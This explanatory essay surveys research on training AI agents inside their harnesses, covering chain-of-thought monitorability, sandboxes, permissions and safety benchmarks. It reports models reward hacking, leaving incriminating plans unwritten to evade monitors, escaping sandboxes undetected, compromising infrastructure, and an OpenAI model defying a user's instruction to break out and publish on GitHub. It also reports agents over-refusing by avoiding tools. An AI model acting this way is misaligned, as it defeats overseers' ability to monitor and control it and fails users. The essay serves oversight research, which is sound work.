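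Across all of Plaut's training runs, the safer a model became, the less helpful it was ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both at once did not remove this trade-off, although some recorded attempts were both safe and helpful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a steeper trade-off when Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on examples of safe agent behaviour. The model learned to avoid tools, so its score on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%.

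A better method can largely avoid this drawback. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, which trains an agent to plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then either act or refuse. A language model sets the reward by comparing whole attempts, so an agent gains nothing on harmless tasks by avoiding all tools. MOSAIC halved Qwen2.5-7B's score on harmful tasks. In another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it nearly doubled the number of harmless tasks completed.

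### Setting, amount and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training in agentic scenarios does not always work better than safety training in chat, so the setting is not all that matters. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in invented dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Then they compared several kinds of extra training.

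| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar agentic dilemmas, with the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar agentic dilemmas, with the right choice and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The chats involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma rather than the model, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much agentic data. In the last step of preparing the chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. In this experiment, the explanations in the answers therefore mattered more than the setting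 or the amount of data.

Training on scenarios that closely match a test can also give a misleading score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

The setting still had some effect. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to chat exercises with harmful requests, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The model improved faster in the agentic dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The gain was small, and since the tools and system prompts changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

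Whether such training survives later reinforcement learning depends on what that stage rewards. Anthropic found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, though the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that a small amount of conflicting data could undo the effects of a similar method.

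In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for hacking in agentic coding tasks. Without the constitution training, the model's rate of hacking on one set of new coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution training also learned to hack in coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during the same run did not reduce this hacking. On single-turn writing tasks, however, they hacked less than the original model did after the same coding training.

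This suggests that more safety training in conversation won't reliably offset a reward for bad behaviour in the harness. A few million tokens of well-reasoned chat can improve an agent's conduct considerably when later training doesn't reward bad behaviour. For harness-native training, the most useful comparison would train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks in the same harness. One copy would also get safety training in chat, and the other would get an equal amount, equally well reasoned, in that harness. None of these studies made that comparison, so the effect of the setting by itself remains unmeasured.

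## Whether people can still read what the agent is doing

Safety training may not cover everything an agent does in a harness, so people also need to be able to notice harmful work while it is happening. In 2023, when most harnesses ran models whose training was already finished, several writers argued that this would be fairly easy because people can read the steps an agent writes out. They considered such an agent safer than a network trained end to end to get results. Harness-native training changes the conditions that argument depended on.

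### The argument from readable steps

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a language model agent as a set of model calls that each do a job people understand and exchange results in a form people can read. He argued that an agent such as Auto-GPT chooses steps that a person would rate highly, so its developers don't need a measurable goal of the kind that invites reward hacking. Dividing up the work also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. Christiano thought deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, would be less likely in agents with "interfaces that are designed by humans rather than optimized". However, he expected progress on such agents to have little bearing on systems optimised end to end.

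The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents are safer partly because people can read their plans. Their model case was a simulated town whose residents store observations, goals and daily plans as English sentences. An overseer can read the plan and switch the agent off. They responded to the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own by arguing that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent. They added that its weights stay fixed in use, so it could pursue a long plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where an overseer could read it.

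Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much this kind of agent could reduce the risk of catastrophe. They started from an earlier estimate by Joe Carlsmith, which multiplied four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they disempower humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Carlsmith's result was $0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx10\%$, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divided the first and third factors by ten and halved the second, which gives about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, they got 1.9%. Their figures are illustrative and assume that developers widely adopt this kind of agent.

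Both versions assume that people can understand the steps into which the agent divides its work, and that the text of those steps contains the reasoning that determines what the agent does. They also assume that training puts no pressure on the text that could make it inaccurate about what the agent is doing.

### The objection that developers would train the whole agent

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that developers would stop at hand-built steps. The commenter expected them to train models by reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the network, where it would be hard to audit. Christiano replied that much of models' useful work already came from written reasoning and human-style tool use, and guessed that end-to-end training would add little.

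Each was partly right. Agents in 2026 work by writing out their reasoning and calling tools. But end-to-end training has added a lot, as the LEGO-RL results show, and developers now train on the kind of measurable goal that Christiano's agents did not need, which has brought reward hacking.

A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay said that developers were already adjusting models' weights based on how they behaved on fairly long tasks, which in effect tells a model that it will run an agent. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate is "something quite different from a language agent". By that definition, the essay's estimate may not cover a model trained inside its own harness.

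Two facts behind the essay's argument have also changed. Cursor now updates Composer's weights about every five hours from live use, so a tendency can persist from one session to the next without appearing in any file. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its outputs to be excluded from training. That model clearly had some information about its role. OpenAI could presumably report these cases because the model wrote its reasoning down, so they are also evidence that reading a model's reasoning is useful.

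The objection became more specific after OpenAI released o1 and o3, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Critics argued that since the reward depended on the final answer, nobody could assume that the written reasoning had produced that answer. A harness that displays every step would then offer much less protection than it seems to.

Defenders of reinforcement learning replied by comparing models of equal ability. Suppose a large model learns to do a calculation in one pass through its network, while a small one can do it only by writing out each step. The small model is easier to check, even if reinforcement learning taught it to write the steps. An overseer can confirm that the steps matter by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes. Both sides can accept this example, but they disagree about whether capable models will still need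 to write out their steps.

### Which premise each degree of coupling weakens

The table applies the three premises to the four arrangements described at the start.

| Arrangement | People understand the steps | The text carries the reasoning | No training pressure on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model in a hand-written harness | Yes, people designed them | Depends on the model | None from this harness, though earlier training may have applied some |
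| Model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories | Yes | Weaker, since the model may copy reasoning it does not use | Weaker, since training targets the wording |
| Harness-native reinforcement learning | Mostly, though the model chooses more of the steps | Uncertain | Fails, since updates change the reasoning text |
| Model and harness both changed | Weaker, since a search or the model writes parts of the harness | Uncertain | Fails, and the format of the steps changes too |

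Training a small model to imitate a recorded agent directly shapes the wording of its output. The model can learn to write "I should run the test first" because the recorded agent wrote it, whether or not that sentence affects the model's next command. Its text then looks the same as the recorded agent's but is weaker evidence about the model that wrote it.

Joint training is the only arrangement that undermines Christiano's point about human-designed interfaces. It does so only to a limited extent as long as people can still read the generated harness, as they can in HarnessX.

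### Reasoning that the model does not need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, indirectly tests the remaining two premises. It examines how pretraining, network architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect two proxies for the monitorability of a model's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. The first, no-CoT capability, is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The second, CoT controllability, is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by leaving something out.

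Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it has learned to. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without writing, and so do some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability instead. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, while calling both measures imperfect proxies.

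This division matters for harnesses because general pretraining usually comes before any training in one. A finished model placed in a hand-written harness keeps whatever ability to reason without writing it gained in pretraining, so its text may not carry its reasoning even if it was never trained in that harness. Harness-native training is more likely to affect controllability.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence from several sources for the link with perplexity. Some of it comes from the OpenAI study, so the two are not independent. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI's standard tests found Astra less monitorable than earlier models,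 according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Architecture is a plausible cause, but Astra differs from its predecessors in other ways too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported the same general trend from its tests of models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. Seven months earlier, in May, Taylor had given a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" and that overseers could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, but that the foundations of this oversight were likely to erode.

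*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had explicitly told the models to leave this content out, and it gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use.

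These results show what models can leave unwritten, but not what they leave out in practice. A mathematics problem also includes all the information needed to solve it, whereas an agent fixing a program has to open files and run tests to find out what is wrong. Those tool calls appear in the record however little reasoning the agent writes down.

### How reward reaches the reasoning

A verifier that runs tests never reads the reasoning, yet training still changes it. Suppose that in context $c$ the model writes reasoning $z$ and then action $a$, and the attempt earns advantage $\hat A$. The update follows

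$$\hat A\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid c)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c,z)\big].$$

The first term makes the reasoning itself more or less probable. Under this reward, reasoning that leads to passing tests becomes more common, whether or not a person would find it clear. An openly written plan to cheat gets the same reward as an unwritten one, so the reward does not favour hiding anything.

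That changes if a monitor's verdict enters the reward. In an invented example, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, cheating earns 1, and the trainer subtracts 0.8 whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. Cheating with a written plan now earns 0.2, less than honest work, but cheating without one still earns 1. If the model ever cheats without writing down a plan, training will favour that behaviour over both alternatives, and the monitor will raise fewer alarms.

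*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such monitor pressure among several known threats and adds reward misspecification as another. Two of the other known threats are particularly relevant to harness training. Reasoning can accidentally leak into what a grader sees. Also, because the same weights write both the reasoning and the output that earns reward, a style trained into the output may spread to the reasoning.

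A penalty for effort can change a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it. Cursor's reward, for example, falls as an attempt uses more tokens. If the count includes reasoning tokens, the model earns a higher reward by writing less reasoning, and it may drop the sentences that most help an overseer if it can complete the task without them.

Direct measurements were reassuring at first. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, because it passes no good cases. Reinforcement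 learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not meaningfully lower the score.

A monitor with a respectable score can still create a lot of work for the people who handle its alarms. If 10 runs in 10,000 go wrong, the monitor in this example would catch 9 of them but also raise about 500 false alarms.

Evidence is mixed on how well models can control their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more post-training. That appears to conflict with the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control. The effect may depend on the kind of training, since a model rewarded for following instructions closely gets more relevant practice than one rewarded only for correct answers.

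Controllability is also an uncertain predictor of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and six monitoring tests, in which a monitor saw the reasoning but not the final answer. The strength of the relationship varied with the test and the kind of control requested. If controllability rose after harness training, that would therefore be a reason to measure monitorability directly, but it would not by itself show that monitorability had fallen.

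### Actions, reasoning and messages between agents

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that an overseer can use any available evidence. For an agent in a harness, the main records are its tool calls, its visible reasoning and its messages with other agents. Joint training affects each of these differently.

The record of actions is the most durable. A tool call has no effect until the harness reads it, so the harness can log every call regardless of what the model has learned. But training and harness changes can alter how much each entry reveals. HarnessAdapt-RL, for example, produced a tool that ran the relevant tests while preparing a repair, so one logged call covered several steps. A model can also combine many steps by writing a long script and running it with a single command, although the script remains in the log.

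An agent's purpose is often unclear from its actions alone. Deleting a log file may be routine tidying or an attempt to hide something, and a monitor that can't see the agent's reasoning has to judge from what happened before and after. In AISI's tests in simulated sandboxes, recent models escaped undetected more often than earlier ones when the monitor saw only their actions, though it still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

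Visible reasoning can show why an agent acted, but only if the model is honest and the reader has access to the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what outsiders can check about deployed AI, found in May that OpenAI's other customers, like Codex users, get only summaries of it. Anthropic offers several display settings, and the default for its Fable and Mythos models omits the reasoning. A company can therefore read its agent's reasoning while its customers see only the log of actions.

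A weak monitor can miss a plan that the agent has written out in full. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches harm. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition, so that developers can find the first condition in the chain that failed. For a jointly trained agent, this would help developers tell whether the model has stopped writing out its plans or the monitor can no longer follow the harness after it changed.

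Reasoning can also move from one record to another. When Composer began to write long reasoning in code comments, a monitor that read only the designated reasoning would have missed it, but the comments were still in the log as part of the edits. An overseer who compares the two records is more likely to notice such a shift.

Christiano's point about interfaces applies most directly to messages between agents. In a hand-written harness, a programmer can require every hand-off to name the task, the files and the user's restrictions in plain language. If a developer trains the delegating model and its sub-agents together and rewards only the final result, a private abbreviation that works for both gets the same reward as a full sentence. A penalty on tokens would favour the abbreviation. LEGO-RL avoids part of this pressure because it does not train on calls by sub-agents.

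Whether trained agents drift towards private shorthand is an open question, and public accounts of commercial products provide little evidence. A developer could test for it by having another model paraphrase each message before delivery. If the agents' success rate falls sharply even though the paraphrases keep the plain meaning, the agents were relying on something a human reader would miss. The same test works for written reasoning if the model has to continue from the paraphrase.

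### How readability could survive

Part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument still holds for agents trained in a harness. Within a run, the model carries nothing from one call to the next except what the harness returns to it. Anything it learns, such as which file contains the fault, has to pass through the context or a stored file. Work that would take a person many hours is also well beyond the 40-minute problems Astra solved without writing. A general habit needs no such record because the weights can produce it at every call, but a detailed plan for a particular long task is hard to carry out without leaving traces.

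Those traces help only if the overseer can read them. A developer could keep compacted records in plain text, or at least store a readable copy of everything the model receives. The harness could also save every message between agents. The developer could do all of this and still train the model with reinforcement learning.

Developers can also withhold the model's reasoning from graders. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls monitorability fragile and asks developers to consider it when they make training decisions. OpenAI aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, but later found that it had accidentally done so for several models. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. This suggests that a limited amount of accidental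 grading need not make the reasoning useless for monitoring. Withholding reasoning from graders does not, however, help people monitor reasoning that the model never needed to write down.

Training may even repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

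$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is what remains after someone reads the reasoning $Z$. If two outputs are equally likely, reasoning that settles which one will follow provides one bit, and empty phrases provide none. The method needs no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one.

Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training that taught it to evade a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It made all three more monitorable. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning of models without such damage. The damaged models were test cases with known faults, so it is not yet known whether the method would work on a large agent after long training in a commercial harness.

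The 2023 argument assumed there would be no training pressure on the reasoning. This method applies such pressure deliberately, but it rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the output. That reasoning may still leave out the motive. For example, "next I will edit the test file" predicts the edit without explaining why the agent wants to make it. In a harness, the log will show that edit anyway, so a more useful version might reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the agent does several calls later.

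## Which limits hold whatever the model has learned

Someone who can read everything an agent does may still notice a harmful action too late, so developers also limit what the agent can do. Suppose a user tells an agent to leave the archive folder alone. A model trained to respect such instructions will probably avoid the folder, but if the harness runs every command in a sandbox where the archive is read-only, a command to delete it will fail regardless of why the model wrote it.

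In the notation used for the loop, let $F$ be the set of states in which the archive is damaged. A learned limit makes the policy $\pi_\theta$ unlikely to choose an action that leads to $F$. An enforced limit is a property of the harness:

$$T_H(F\mid s,a)=0\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ outside } F.$$

This condition does not depend on the weights $\theta$, so it holds however the model is trained. A learned limit is not guaranteed to hold. If a model breaks the limit on one in a thousand calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a thousand calls is $1-0.999^{1000}$, about 63%.

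The condition is hard to meet, though, because "every action" includes commands that the sandbox's programmers never considered. Real code has flaws, and whether a flaw matters depends on how good the model is at finding it. So even though an enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's inclinations, it can depend on the model's skill, which training also changes. In *Agent harness engineering*, an article from the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) argues that capabilities are moving into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy have to stay in infrastructure.

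### What each limit stops and what it assumes

Permissions determine which tools, files and records an agent may use. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives every tool a risk level and issues permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses. The harness's code checks the permission before any other model judges the call, so a forbidden call fails however good the agent's reason sounds. Permissions don't depend on the model's honesty, but they prevent a harmful result only if it requires at least one forbidden step. For example, a financial agent permitted both to sell assets and to pay outside accounts could empty a customer's account without taking a forbidden step.

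Isolation limits what a command can reach, whatever the command is. A sandbox without network access stops an agent from sending data out even if nobody has listed the ways it might try. This assumes the model can't find a flaw in the sandbox or in a service the sandbox shares with other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

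OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that security controls must be independent of one another. Two barriers that each have a 1% chance of failing will both fail once in 10,000 cases if their failures are independent, but can both fail once in 100 if they rely on the same faulty service.

Requiring approval delays an action until somebody agrees to it, which suits actions that are sometimes right but hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's records. It depends on the harness recognising such actions and on the approver being able to tell from the request what will happen. An approver who reads the model's own explanation is relying on text that training has shaped. Automated approval has the same weakness. In Lin and colleagues' design, fixed rules approve low-risk calls and block high-risk ones, and a separate model judges the rest after reading the call and the agent's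 recent reasoning. If that reasoning leaves out the purpose of the call, the judge has less information to base its decision on.

Reviewing the whole trajectory can catch a sequence in which each step is acceptable on its own, such as the sale followed by the payment. This works only if the agent's record is readable enough to show the purpose and a reviewer gets to it before the damage is done. A harness can save checkpoints and restore an earlier state, as Lin and colleagues' does, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

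The record also has to contain the facts a monitor needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed existing agent trajectories through an automatic monitor, the logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. Without these details, a monitor can't check a rule such as "delete only after approval" and can only flag every deletion.

### Correct answers with violations on the way

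Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, measured how often agents cross boundaries while doing legitimate work. Their benchmark, HarnessAudit, has 210 tasks in eight domains: finance, e-commerce, healthcare, office work, social interaction, daily life, legal compliance and software engineering. A team of agents with different roles handles each task. In healthcare, for example, a coordinator is supposed to delegate clinical questions to specialists. If the coordinator opens a private patient record itself, the final answer may still be the same, and a test that checks only the answer would pass the run.

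Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness, seven of which used OpenClaw. After each run, a program checked the log against rules on tools, protected resources and information sharing. Under every harness, an average of more than half the agents in a team committed a violation in a task.

The paper's main figures are adherence scores, which start at 1 for each task. Every minor violation subtracts 0.15 and every serious one 0.30, down to a minimum of 0. The table gives the average scores for seven of the ten combinations, with the share of the task completed in the last column.

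| Model | Harness | Tool use | Resource access | Information flow | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
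| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Resource access was the weakest area for all ten. GPT-5.4 scored 0.14 in Codex, which means an average penalty of 0.86, equivalent to nearly three serious violations in every task. Gemini had the best overall score, which combines safety with completion, at 0.41, although the paper's text gives the best as 0.32.

All three models completed more of the work in their own company's harness than in OpenClaw. The two Claude models were also safer there, while GPT-5.4 was less safe. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex. This explanation is likely because the scoring counts repeated violations in full and doesn't adjust for the number of actions.

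Liu and colleagues gave the agents only the user's goal, a role and a set of tools, and hid the rules from them, so these scores don't measure disobedience. A call to a tool that the task didn't need can count as a minor violation. The forbidden tools also stayed available throughout, so the benchmark shows what happens when a boundary is written down but the harness doesn't enforce it.

The benchmark specifies 11,586 pairs of role and tool, of which 1,789 are required and 5,861 forbidden. A harness that rejected the forbidden pairs would have prevented many of the violations, including every serious tool violation, whatever the model. But the benchmark's builders could list those pairs because they already knew how to solve each task. A company that deploys an agent on new tasks has to guess which tools the agent will need, and if it allows too few, the agent can't finish.

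### Rules fitted to a frozen model

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for the right rules and builds a safety harness for each combination of model and domain, without changing the model's weights. The harness has two parts: a plain-language policy for how models should judge a request, and a program that selects which checks to run and blocks any call that fails them.

In each round, a model called the Designer reads a description of the domain and the record of earlier failures, then writes a harness. A second model, which never sees the test tasks, looks for rules that depend on incidental details of those tasks, such as a particular file name, and sends them back. The surviving harness then runs on larger and larger sets of harmless and harmful tasks. The search counts lost useful work as well as successful attacks, because otherwise a harness that blocked everything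 would win.

Li, Ma and colleagues searched for fifteen harnesses, one for each of five models in file management, finance and telecoms. On tasks held back from the search, the average success rate fell from 50.9% to 12.6% for harmful requests from users, and from 40.4% to 7.4% for planted instructions. The average of the two fell from 45.6% to 10.0%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Progent, an existing defence that uses the same design for every model, allowed about as many attacks to succeed but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 56.4%.

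One large failure is not visible in the average. In file management, 74.3% of harmful requests to DeepSeek V4-Flash still succeeded, down from 94.3%, while the same model's rate in telecoms fell from 82.9% to 2.9%. Each rate comes from 35 attacks, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 74.3% and 2.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

A harness can have a separate copy of the model read incoming text for planted instructions, but this check depends on the model because the copy can recognise only what the original would. The search kept such a reader in just two of the fifteen harnesses, both for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model. All fifteen check the proposed action against what the user asked for. In one finance task, a planted instruction turned an order to buy shares into an order to sell them. The harness never identified the planted text, but it blocked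 the sale because the user had asked for a purchase.

The search also deleted rules. In one telecoms harness, a general safety policy stopped no attacks that the specific checks had missed, and it reduced useful work by 10 points. Smaller harnesses are also easier to review. Without the second model's criticism, the selected harnesses did at least as well on the tasks used in the search but scored 19.5 points lower on new tasks.

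Fitting a harness to a frozen model assumes that the model won't be trained further. Sonnet's file-management harness mostly supports the model's own judgement, with a reminder about untrusted text and two checks by a separate copy of Sonnet. If later training made Sonnet less careful, the copy would presumably become less careful too. GLM-5's harness has fixed filters for dangerous commands and secret files, and these would work the same after an update. *Evolution Under Fire* found that a harness can keep working after a change of model, but the developer of a product like Composer, whose weights change every five hours, would have to keep retesting the checks that rely on the model's judgement.

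Lin and colleagues' fixed design illustrates how a poor fit can reduce useful work. They report that it cuts unsafe behaviour by about 38% and attack success by about 42% while preserving useful work. When Li, Ma and colleagues ran it on three models, it reduced attacks, but the share of work completed under attack fell from 61.6% to 44.8%. They were testing their own adaptation of a competing method, which may not have been the best possible version.

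### Changing the harness and the weights together

*SafeEvolve* updates both. It collects finished attempts, and another model proposes a change to one part of the harness, either the safety prompt or one of the written skills that the harness retrieves for a task. The system tests the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the change only if the score rises and nothing important gets worse. The model then learns to use the skills, first by imitating successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. For a task with a planted instruction, the reward is

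$$R=\lambda_U U+\lambda_S S+\lambda_{US}\,U S,$$

where $U$ scores the useful work, $S$ scores safety and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The last term pays extra when the agent ignores the planted instruction and also finishes the job.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-4B fell by two thirds, from 2.37% to 0.79%. The rate started low, so this is a drop of only 1.58 percentage points. The evolved skills alone, used with the original weights, lowered the rate to 0.92%, so 92% of the improvement didn't need training.

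Training helped more on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests from users. The skills alone reduced the harm score from 56.45 to 16.80, and training reduced it further to 12.27. But the score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 83.09 to 77.46 with the skills and to 71.31 after training. On AgentDojo, training a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, raised the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 49.5% with skills alone to 60.8%, while its attack success rate rose slightly, from 2.03% to 2.42%.

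Reinforcement learning with the same reward but without the evolved harness raised Qwen3.5-4B's harm score to 63.82 and cut its useful work under attack on AgentDojo from 60.04% to 26.48%. The harness's written guidance therefore seems to have helped the model learn sensible behavior from the reward.

The two methods leave different things for a reviewer to inspect.

| Part of the agent | EvoSafeHarness | *SafeEvolve* |
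|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | Rewritten, readable | Rewritten, readable, with a history of each change |
| Code that blocks actions | Rewritten, readable and testable | Not changed |
| Weights | Not changed | Trained, testable only by running the model |

*SafeEvolve* calls its harness changes auditable and reversible, and they are. A reviewer can see which failure led to a skill and remove the skill later. But a skill is advice, which works only if the model follows it, and removing it doesn't remove what the model learned while the skill was in place. A reviewer can test the blocking code in EvoSafeHarness on a thousand invented calls and see which ones get through, without running the protected model. The exception is any check that relies on another model's verdict. The code guarantees that the check runs and that its verdict is enforced, but the verdict is as hard to predict as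 any other model output.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when a more persistent model ran under limits that had been adequate before. The internal model was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to it under monitoring.

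Earlier models usually stopped at a sandbox restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, got past the sandbox to publish there. In another case, it worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions, and stated this aim in its reasoning.

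OpenAI paused access because its existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, a problem that compaction can aggravate, and trained the model to remember them better. This strengthened a learned limit, and OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer. The company also added a monitor that doesn't depend on what the model remembers. It reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

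Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI gives no counts. The replayed situations also resembled the failures that had guided the redesign, so the test provides little evidence of how the safeguards would handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

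The training and the monitor probably complement each other. A model that remembers its instructions triggers fewer interruptions, and the monitor covers the cases in which the model forgets. Fewer interruptions matter because a monitor that stops a session every few minutes soon becomes a nuisance, and OpenAI has had to tune its first, cautious version to interrupt less.

### Safeguards during training

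Whether agents should also train with these safeguards is harder to settle. The argument for doing so is that a model learns from what it practises, so an agent like KCoder, trained without approval prompts, gets no practice in being refused permission. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards restraint. Its graders assess how an agent completed a task, and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other exercises teach models to stay within their original permissions after they find new tools or exposed passwords.

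The surrounding harness can also change behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate of compromise can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT harness and system prompt. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the rest of the harness. Still, if a model behaves far worse in a bare environment, training it there gives the bad behaviour more chances to earn reward.

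The case against having the barrier in place during training is that training also rewards an agent for finding weak points in it. Suppose a task is impossible as set up, so an honest attempt always scores 0, and that 2% of attempts get round the barrier and score 1. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one such success is $1-0.98^8$, or about 15%. If exactly one attempt succeeds, its group-relative advantage is +2.65. Without the barrier in training, the agent wouldn't learn to get round it.

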